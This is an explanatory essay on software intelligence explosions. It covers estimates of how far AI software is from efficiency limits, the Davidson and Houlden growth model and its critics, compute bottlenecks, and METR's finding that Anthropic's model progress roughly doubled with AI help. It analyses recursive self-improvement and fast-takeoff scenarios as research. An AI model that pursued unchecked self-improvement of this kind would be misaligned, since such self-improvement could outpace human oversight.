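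It is hard to say how much the brain's physical constraints limit its learning. Signals between distant parts of the brain travel slowly. A synapse can adjust only according to what happens near it, whereas AI training can adjust every parameter in a network according to its effect on the final answer. Transformers also use the same parameters in many places at once, which the brain can't do. But chips have constraints too, especially on access to memory. Evolution could also adapt the brain's hardware and learning rules to each other, while an AI limited to existing chips could change only the software.

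The factor for variation between people reflects how much cognitive ability differs within a single species. Forethought suggests that combining all the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by over 100 IQ points. Better learning rules might go further, because evolution searches blindly and often produces poor designs, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started. An AI could write a learning algorithm too long to fit in a genome, or put knowledge directly into a program instead of learning it. Copies of an AI could also share their internal states directly, instead of coordinating through language as people do.

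Multiplying the seven lower figures gives about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude. Multiplying the upper figures gives 9 × 10¹³, or about fourteen. Forethought considers fourteen extremely high and suspects that some of the gains overlap. For example, a mutation that makes someone more intelligent may do so by improving their learning rule, so including both would count the same gain twice. Forethought therefore lowers the upper end to ten. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude between AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

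The cut from fourteen to ten is a judgement. The lower end is also less cautious than it looks, because every factor has a minimum of at least three, so the method cannot produce a small answer. If the six smaller factors were each only 1.5, the brain would be about two orders of magnitude from the limits instead of four.

A reduction of sixteen orders of magnitude in the computation needed to train the same AI would be absurd. It would shrink a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to 10¹² FLOP, which one modern chip can do in about a thousandth of a second. Forethought's figures for gains beyond the brain instead describe how much more capable an AI the same run could produce, measured by how much more computation today's methods would need to match it. But the gap between AI and the brain is a difference in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Adding the two figures assumes that an improvement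 that reduces computation at human level would reduce it by the same number of orders of magnitude at much higher levels. The evidence on scale-dependent improvements gives reason to doubt this, though the error could go in either direction.

### An earlier estimate and the dispute over the evidence

Six months earlier, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, had estimated about 13 orders of magnitude. They used GPT-6 as their example of an advanced system and, extrapolating the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4, assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ FLOP. This put GPT-6 five orders of magnitude behind the brain. They added 4 to 12 for improvements beyond the brain, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

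GPT-6 Astra used about a hundredth of the compute assumed in that estimate, so the gap to the brain is three orders of magnitude instead of five. With the rest unchanged, the total falls to between 7 and 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 11, the same as in the later paper. This agreement means little, because both estimates rely on nearly the same guesses about how far the brain is from the limits.

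One reader objected that the later paper contains almost no evidence about those limits. The reader asked why better learning rules should yield a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or three million, and why the gain from better data should stop at 300. The known laws of physics hardly restrict either figure. More broadly, the reader worried that equations and simulations would make guesses look like measurements.

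Davidson agreed that the figure for better learning rules was especially ungrounded, because it covered all the improvements nobody had thought of. The paper's estimates came from asking various people how AI might surpass the brain and how large they guessed each gain would be, then having others review the answers. Davidson conceded that the paper probably understated the uncertainty, and added more warnings to the text. Davidson thought a week of research and expert interviews might substantially improve the estimate.

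But Davidson rejected the claim that there was no evidence. The comparison with the brain gives some idea of the first part of the distance to optimal algorithms, and readers can see where several of the other figures come from. The interviews also turned up several important improvements beyond the brain, though they could have turned up none. Finally, a gain of ten orders of magnitude would be more than machine learning has ever achieved and comparable to the whole history of improvement in computer hardware, which is a reason to doubt larger figures.

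The reader's objection is strongest against the upper end of the range. A gain of 16 orders of magnitude would be surprising given past progress, but we can't tell from past progress where the limit is. Davidson's defence better supports the modest claim that the brain is not the limit, since several of the brain's handicaps plainly don't apply to software. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain for language models is a little over four orders of magnitude, which is below even the low end of Forethought's range.

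### The case that the brain is already efficient

Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with the brain. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could become about a million times more efficient after AI matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion might compress decades of progress into a short time. But if the brain is near the practical limits, engineers will have made most of the possible improvements by the time they match it, and takeoff will be slower.

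In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell applied this argument to Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's computation was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The limit comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 0.02 electronvolts of heat.

Cannell argued that a brain needs far more than this minimum for each operation. A synapse multiplies a signal by the strength of its connection, using a noisy analogue current. For 8 bits of precision, the current must contain about 100,000 charged particles for the signal to be distinguishable from the noise. Performing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such operations per second takes between 0.1 and 1 watt, and sending signals along the brain's wiring takes about as much again. The brain has about 10 watts for computation, so on this account it is within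 roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a physics-based reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, argues that nothing in physics requires a computer to multiply with analogue currents. By DaemonicSigil's calculation, a digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate for the analogue method. There is also no minimum energy needed to move information. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting wires could in principle carry signals without losing energy as heat.

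The two sets of figures lead to opposite answers about whether a millionfold improvement in energy efficiency is possible. Ten watts divided among 10¹⁴ operations per second is about 600,000 electronvolts per operation, so a millionfold improvement would leave 0.6 electronvolts. That is thousands of times too little if synapses must be analogue, but just enough for DaemonicSigil's digital device.

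Cannell answered that the claim had always concerned conventional computers, the only kind that people know how to build, and agreed to state this more carefully in future. This narrower claim is compatible with DaemonicSigil's. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, argued that evolution has presumably optimised the brain heavily to save energy because the brain uses so much of it. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, also a physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. These two views can be reconciled, since evolution may have done well with the materials available and still be far from what physics allows.

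### Efficient hardware can run an inefficient algorithm

For software self-improvement, the dispute over thermodynamics is mostly beside the point. The energy that a task requires is a product of two quantities:

energy for a task = number of operations × energy per operation

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy per operation, but an AI that rewrites its own code on fixed chips can reduce only the number of operations. Even a computer at the thermodynamic limit would waste most of its energy if it sorted a long list by insertion sort, because that algorithm uses far more operations than necessary.

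Commenters made this objection to Cannell. One pointed out that nobody expects an AI to change the thermodynamic efficiency of its chips by rewriting its code. Another, under *Brain Efficiency*, thought takeoff depended on when somebody found algorithms as capable as the brain's, not on how close the hardware was to its limits. A third noted that engineers can remove many parts of a large neural network with little effect on what it does, and suspected the same was true of neurons. If so, every synapse could be nearly perfect as a device even if much of the brain's activity was unnecessary.

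Davidson and colleagues count improvements in chips separately from their 13 orders of magnitude for software. They estimate that chips could do about 200 times more computation per joule with current technology, and over a million times more at Landauer's limit.

*Brain Efficiency* also sets aside the efficiency of the methods that people learn, such as ways of discovering physical theories or designing AI algorithms. Cannell argues that the brain's learning algorithm is efficient, but admitted in the exchange with DaemonicSigil that this argument was "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. The argument relies partly on the speed of vision. People recognise objects in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step in the brain takes about ten milliseconds, so recognition takes only about ten to a hundred sequential steps. This is good evidence that the brain wastes few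 steps, but thousands of unnecessary neurons could be active during each one.

Comparisons of how much people and AI systems learn from data give mixed results. Cannell estimates that AlphaZero matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years, but it examined at least ten times as many imagined positions for each move. In language, he estimates that GPT-style models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more words than a person to reach human performance. He attributes part of this gap to people's better training material, such as the sights and actions that give words their meaning. These figures support the view that brains learn efficiently, and Forethought's claim that AI is still far from matching them.

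In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argued that a radically better approach than neural networks seems unlikely, because both evolution and AI researchers would have had to miss it. Evolution has experimented with brains for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar designs in distantly related species, and AI researchers then arrived at neural networks too. In video games, Cannell added, programmers reached the limits of each new console within a few years, and nobody will ever run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari.

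This is a fair argument against replacing neural networks with something completely different, but it provides little evidence about how much better one neural network can be than another. LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold difference in training efficiency between them at the scale of 2023. The consoles are also a favourable example for Cannell, because they stayed the same for years and programmers could see immediately whether a game ran faster. Testing a new method for training the largest AI models can take months and cost a lot of money.

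Cannell also argued that retraining would slow self-improvement. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If a human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and each further level took ten times more, an AI that controlled every chip would need more than a week to advance by one level. The hardware estimate is already out of date, since Epoch AI now estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips. The argument also depends on the AI not finding a more efficient way to train. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let it reach the next level with the same compute as the last one.

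The table shows how much room for improvement, in orders of magnitude, the first AGI would have if Cannell is right that no algorithm can do much better than the brain, and how much it would have if Forethought is right that some can. It assumes that a human lifetime of learning uses 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training run of the first AI that can fully automate AI research | If the brain is at the limit | With Forethought's 4 to 10 orders beyond the brain |
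|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0 | 4–10 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 6–12 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 | 7–13 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 | 8–14 |

Cannell expected training human-level AI to take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which would leave room for at most a hundredfold gain if the brain were at the limit of efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about nine times more than the top of that range, and nobody has yet fully automated AI research. If the first company to automate it needs a run that large, its AI could become about a thousand times more efficient just by learning as well as people do, provided its chips can run such an algorithm efficiently.

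## Models that turn room for improvement into takeoff speed

Software that is far from its limits could improve a lot, but reaching those limits might take months or centuries. The speed depends on how much research each improvement needs and how much more research the improved AI can do. Several growth models now combine these two quantities with the distance to the limits.

### When feedback outpaces diminishing returns

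In the Forethought paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson explain the basic condition with a toy model. Suppose a fixed set of computers can run one AGI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AGIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AGIs take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, four AGIs take four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

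Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce also doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the research needed for each doubling grows less than twofold.

The usual measure of this is *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the toy model, *r* is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

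Progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling of software takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any of the research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human effort. For computer vision, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Eth and Davidson get a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general by dividing Sherry and Thompson's median gain of 28 per cent a year for large inputs by the growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer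 science degrees.

These estimates are mostly above 1, but they are based on the number of researchers without accounting for their quality, and they come from decades when computers were getting faster. Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* for AI software is currently between 1 and 4, and lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where software progress could therefore either speed up or slow down.

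### The Davidson and Houlden model

Davidson and Houlden added the distance to the limits in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Leaving out constants that only set the units, their model has two equations:

*dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)*

*R = L^α × C^(1−α)*

*S* is the level of AI software and *R* is research input, which combines cognitive labour *L* with experimental compute *C*. The exponent *α* is the weight of labour relative to compute. *λ* is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

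Two assumptions close the feedback loop. AI does all the research, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*, and *C* stays constant. The growth rate of software is then proportional to *S^(λα−β)*, which gives a simple rule for successive doublings:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* = *λα* and *r* = *λα*/*β*. The returns to parallel labour, *p*, are the number of times the pace of progress would double if labour suddenly doubled. Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, and *p* determines how sharply. Eth and Davidson's illustrations ignore duplicated work and limits on experiments, so *p* is 1. With an *r* of 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last. With the same *r* and Davidson and Houlden's median *p* of 0.3, each takes 13 per cent less.

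If *r* stayed fixed above 1, the software level would become infinite in a finite time. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling and lower *r* by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research, based on the comparison with human learning. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat that distance as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

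The simulation measures software progress in doublings, where one doubling is an improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. By this measure, Davidson and Houlden think software has recently doubled every three months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shorten this to six to include post-training, and halve that to three because efficient training also produces more capable models. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. One year of overall progress therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, and the ceiling is 48 to 128 doublings away.

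### How the estimate of *r* went from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate and adjust it five times:

| Step | Median *r* |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the greater capability that efficient training allows | 2.8 |
| Add improvements in post-training | 4 |
| Stop the growth of compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove discoveries that depend on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
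| Allow for worsening returns before full automation | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles *r*. Small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so the model uses 2. With a factor of 1.7 and no other changes, the final median *r* would have been about 1.0, and progress would not have accelerated.

The cut from 3 to 1.7 has better support. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months with performance held fixed. Davidson and Houlden multiply *r* by 9/16 to remove gains that came from new scales of hardware. The later experiments on scale-dependent improvement imply almost the same reduction.

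The last step depends on the distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that software was about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and will advance three by 2030, so *r* falls by 30%. If the limits had been only six orders of magnitude away, the same progress would have halved *r* to 0.85. A nearby limit can therefore end acceleration sooner or prevent it from starting.

Each of these steps involves judgement, and the paper gives a wide range for *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6. About 60 per cent of that range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale that the simulations use.

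### How much faster research would become at first

The model also needs a starting speed. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much cognitive labour, but progress would speed up by much less because experiments still need computers and parallel researchers duplicate each other's work.

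Davidson and Houlden cite a survey that asked five AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be under this definition. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, a fivefold speed-up would require software to improve 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, researchers said they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. With some further assumptions, this implies a speed-up of 21 times. The model's equations give 15 times.

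Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They reasoned that the other methods might be too optimistic, because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements. The evidence for any particular figure is thin, because only five people answered the question and their answers were nearly three times higher when it was broken into parts.

### A worked example

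Take the median values: an initial speed-up of 8, an *r* of 1.2 and a *p* of 0.3. Software had been doubling every three months, so the first doubling after full automation takes three eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. The next takes 2^(0.3(1/1.2 − 1)), or about 0.97 times as long, which is 11.0 days. After each doubling *r* falls slightly, by an amount that depends on how far away the ceiling is. Carrying the rule forward gives these results:

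| Distance to the ceiling | Doublings to the ceiling | Acceleration ends after | Fastest doubling | AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years of progress | 48 | 8 doublings (2.7 months) | 9.7 days | 3.4 years |
| 11 years of progress | 88 | 15 doublings (4.7 months) | 8.6 days | 4.4 years |
| 16 years of progress | 128 | 22 doublings (6.4 months) | 7.6 days | 5.2 years |

In each case, acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, when *r* has fallen from 1.2 to 1. Progress then continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

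In this example, nearly all the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback loop adds little. If software had kept doubling every 11.4 days, the first year would have brought 32 doublings, or four years of progress. With the near ceiling, the first year brings less than four years of progress because research slows down for most of it.

The distance to the ceiling matters much more when *r* is higher. The next table gives the years of AI progress in the first year for different starting values of *r*, with everything else unchanged:

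| Starting *r* | Ceiling 6 years away | Ceiling 11 years away | Ceiling 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

With an *r* of 0.6, the AI improves by almost the same amount in the first year whether the ceiling on software improvement is 6 or 16 orders of magnitude away, because it doesn't get near either one. With an *r* of 2.4, it gets most of the way to the ceiling within the year, so how much it improves depends largely on how far away the ceiling was. A very inefficient first AGI is therefore a reason to expect a very fast takeoff only if improvements are also fairly easy to find.

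How *r* falls matters as much as its starting value. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their rule could be badly wrong in either direction, and that returns might stay near their current level until software is within an order of magnitude of its limits. If *r* stayed at 1.2 all the way to the ceiling, the AI would make all 11 years of progress in about ten and a half months, instead of 4.4 years of progress in a year. But if many later improvements need experiments too large for the available computers, *r* could fall much sooner than the model assumes. Nobody has come close enough to the limits of AI software to observe directly how returns change there.

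### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise trusting at most one significant figure, so the main results are about 60 per cent and 20 per cent. These figures compare software progress after full automation with past progress from software and hardware combined, so three years of progress in one year means six years' worth of software progress.

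OpenAI took about three years to go from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT and another three to reach its reasoning model o3. Six years of progress corresponds to a millionfold increase in effective compute. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that such an increase might give a company 1,000 times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company that started with 30,000 AIs at the level of top human experts would then have 30 million AIs well above that level.

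Davidson and Houlden's model almost never produces 30 years of progress in one year. They think this would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of room for improvement or a completely new kind of AI. They expect far slower takeoffs than Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who took seriously the possibility of a transition within days or weeks.

One problem with the main simulation is that it begins with a sudden jump in the speed of software progress. If full automation would make progress 30 times faster, somewhat weaker AI might already have made it 10 times faster. Those weaker systems would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation, leaving less room for further gains and a lower *r*.

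Davidson and Houlden therefore tested a variant in which AI at first adds 10 per cent to the pace of research and its contribution grows over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changes, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years in one rises to 32 per cent. The variant starts earlier, when software is less advanced, so it also uses a higher median *r* of 1.7 and a median ceiling 14 years away. They think these higher inputs explain the result, which seems to contradict the worry about easy gains. In this variant, rapid progress can follow a gradual start, but the test doesn't isolate how much difference the lost easy gains would make.

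### Experiments and the supply of compute

In the equations, labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute. With an *α* of 0.5, a hundred times as much labour produces ten times as much research input, and adding more labour always helps. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, to exactly 1.

A lower elasticity would greatly change the results. If it were 0.5 and labour and compute were equally important at the start, even an infinite number of AI researchers could only double the research input, because they would have too little compute to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett, who are sceptical of a software intelligence explosion, doubt that one could last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

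In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from how AI companies respond to changes in the prices of compute and labour. In their first model, which treats all research compute alike, the two inputs are strong substitutes. Their second model accounts for the fact that experiments near the size of the largest models need more compute as those models grow. In that model the elasticity is close to zero, so additional researchers would achieve almost nothing without additional compute. Because the data are limited and the two models' results conflict, the paper is more a reason for uncertainty about the bottleneck than evidence that it exists.

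Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If algorithms improved enough to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment of that size. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the answer was clear, and extrapolate from small models to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

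This reply works well if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. If they must test ideas on models as large as the best current one, efficiency gains won't let them run more experiments, because the company will use the same gains to train a more demanding model. Davidson and Houlden point out, however, that this was also true in the past. Companies had far more compute each year, but the most important experiments grew just as fast, so the number they could run at full scale did not rise. If software improved quickly under those conditions, a fixed supply of compute may be less of a change than it seems. The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and the evidence from scale-dependent improvements suggests that researchers who relied on them would miss some of the most valuable methods.

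### More copies and better researchers

Another problem is that the model treats a more capable AI as equivalent to more copies of a less capable one. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is implausible for research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

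Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks. An intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

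Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated returns on efficiency are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of them.

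The result is close to Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent chance that *r* exceeds 1, but the two figures are not independent, since both models depend on the same uncertain measurements of past software progress. Tadepalli also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which would lower the chance. On the other hand, the model only requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, not to have automated all of them.

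The largest uncertainty is how fast software is becoming more efficient. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Faster progress implies a higher return to research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, if past growth was steady, this return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If inputs as a whole triple every year, Ho and colleagues' estimate that efficiency also triples gives a return of 1, Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain gives 2.1, and Patel and Han's 1.57-fold gain gives 0.4. These are returns when labour and compute grow together, so the return to labour alone would be lower in every case.

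In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how much AI must help with research for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. They put the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents at about 9 per cent, but say it has been rising.

Crossing the threshold might still produce only what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a "growth spurt". AI will probably be best at improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. Once those improvements run out, progress will depend on the parts of AI development where AI helps less. In the Davidson and Houlden model, *r* would then start high and drop long before software as a whole is near its limits.

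An acceleration could also be narrow. An AI might become much better at finding efficient algorithms, where it can measure success immediately, but improve more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or slow feedback. Software efficiency would then be a poor measure of how powerful the AI had become.

### The time each improvement takes

All these models treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design a change, test it and often train a new model before they benefit from it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it can matter more than the size of each gain.

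Growth can become infinite by a particular date only if the AI completes infinitely many loops before then. If the first loop takes six months and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many loops fit into a year. If the loops take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on, their total length has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite. If a loop can never take less than a week, growth can't become infinite in finite time however large the gain from each loop, though it could still be faster than any exponential.

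Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come close to zero. A new way of making chips can take decades to develop, and a better training method takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Ord finds a course with four phases more plausible. AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research, then faster and faster as automation shortens generation times. When they can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off near the limits.

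This argument casts doubt on the fastest scenarios in the Davidson and Houlden model, but it does not refute the model, which has a ceiling and never reaches infinity. At the median values, software always takes at least about a week to double, even with the far ceiling. But with an *r* of 2.4 and the middle ceiling, it doubles in under five hours at the fastest point. If each doubling had to take at least a week, the first year would bring about six years of progress instead of ten. The one-week minimum is invented, but any similar delay would reduce the most extreme results far more than the typical ones.

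Eth and Davidson had considered the time it takes to train new models. They suggested using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, don't need a new training run. When Davidson and Houlden added the trade-off between shorter training and more capable models to their model, the results barely changed. But their model assumes that training time can keep shrinking as software improves, which Ord doubts.

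Ord's analysis also shows that the early stages of an intelligence explosion would be hard to interpret. If AI capabilities grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential but need not be heading for infinity. Returns above 1 over a limited period are some evidence of an explosion, but they can't establish that it will continue. Whether it continues may not matter much for safety. Ord notes that if automation made research ten times faster and the speed never increased again, the world would still see a decade of progress every year.

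### Feedback from outside software

Even if software progress would slow down on fixed hardware, it could accelerate if AI also improved chips and generated the money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and greater output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop would alone.

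In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, and growth reaches infinity within six years. Ord's objection applies to the infinite endpoint, since new chips and factories have long generation times, but not to the finding that a little automation elsewhere can keep growth accelerating. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this acceleration if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

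This route to takeoff doesn't require the first AGI to be far from algorithmic optimality, but it would start more slowly than progress on existing computers because it depends on building and powering new machines.

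## What AI companies have gained from automating their own research

The growth models all depend on how much faster AI improves when AI does the research. No company has fully automated AI research, but several have automated part of it, and their experience provides some evidence. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and gave METR access to internal data in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

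### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI within the company. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR did not ask to use those models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, but it learned when each one became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

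METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Other ways of analysing the data give different answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
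|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how difficult the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR thought that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the second row better shows how little can be concluded from the benchmarks. METR thought the figure in the third row might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

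One unusually good model could also make a steady trend look like an acceleration. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old trend, whereas Claude Mythos Preview was nearly six points above it. A LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. METR also found a lasting change more plausible after adding the unreleased models. But Anthropic progressed fairly slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

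METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence for judging how inefficient AI software still is. Even full access might not have settled the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

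Anthropic's own figures supported the same conclusion. In a public report in August, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, so the announcement adds little evidence about past ones.

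Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz says METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. If Anthropic's software were close to its limits, each improvement should be getting much harder to find, so this finding is some evidence that it isn't close. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, which covers only the next year.

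### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors played a large part in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

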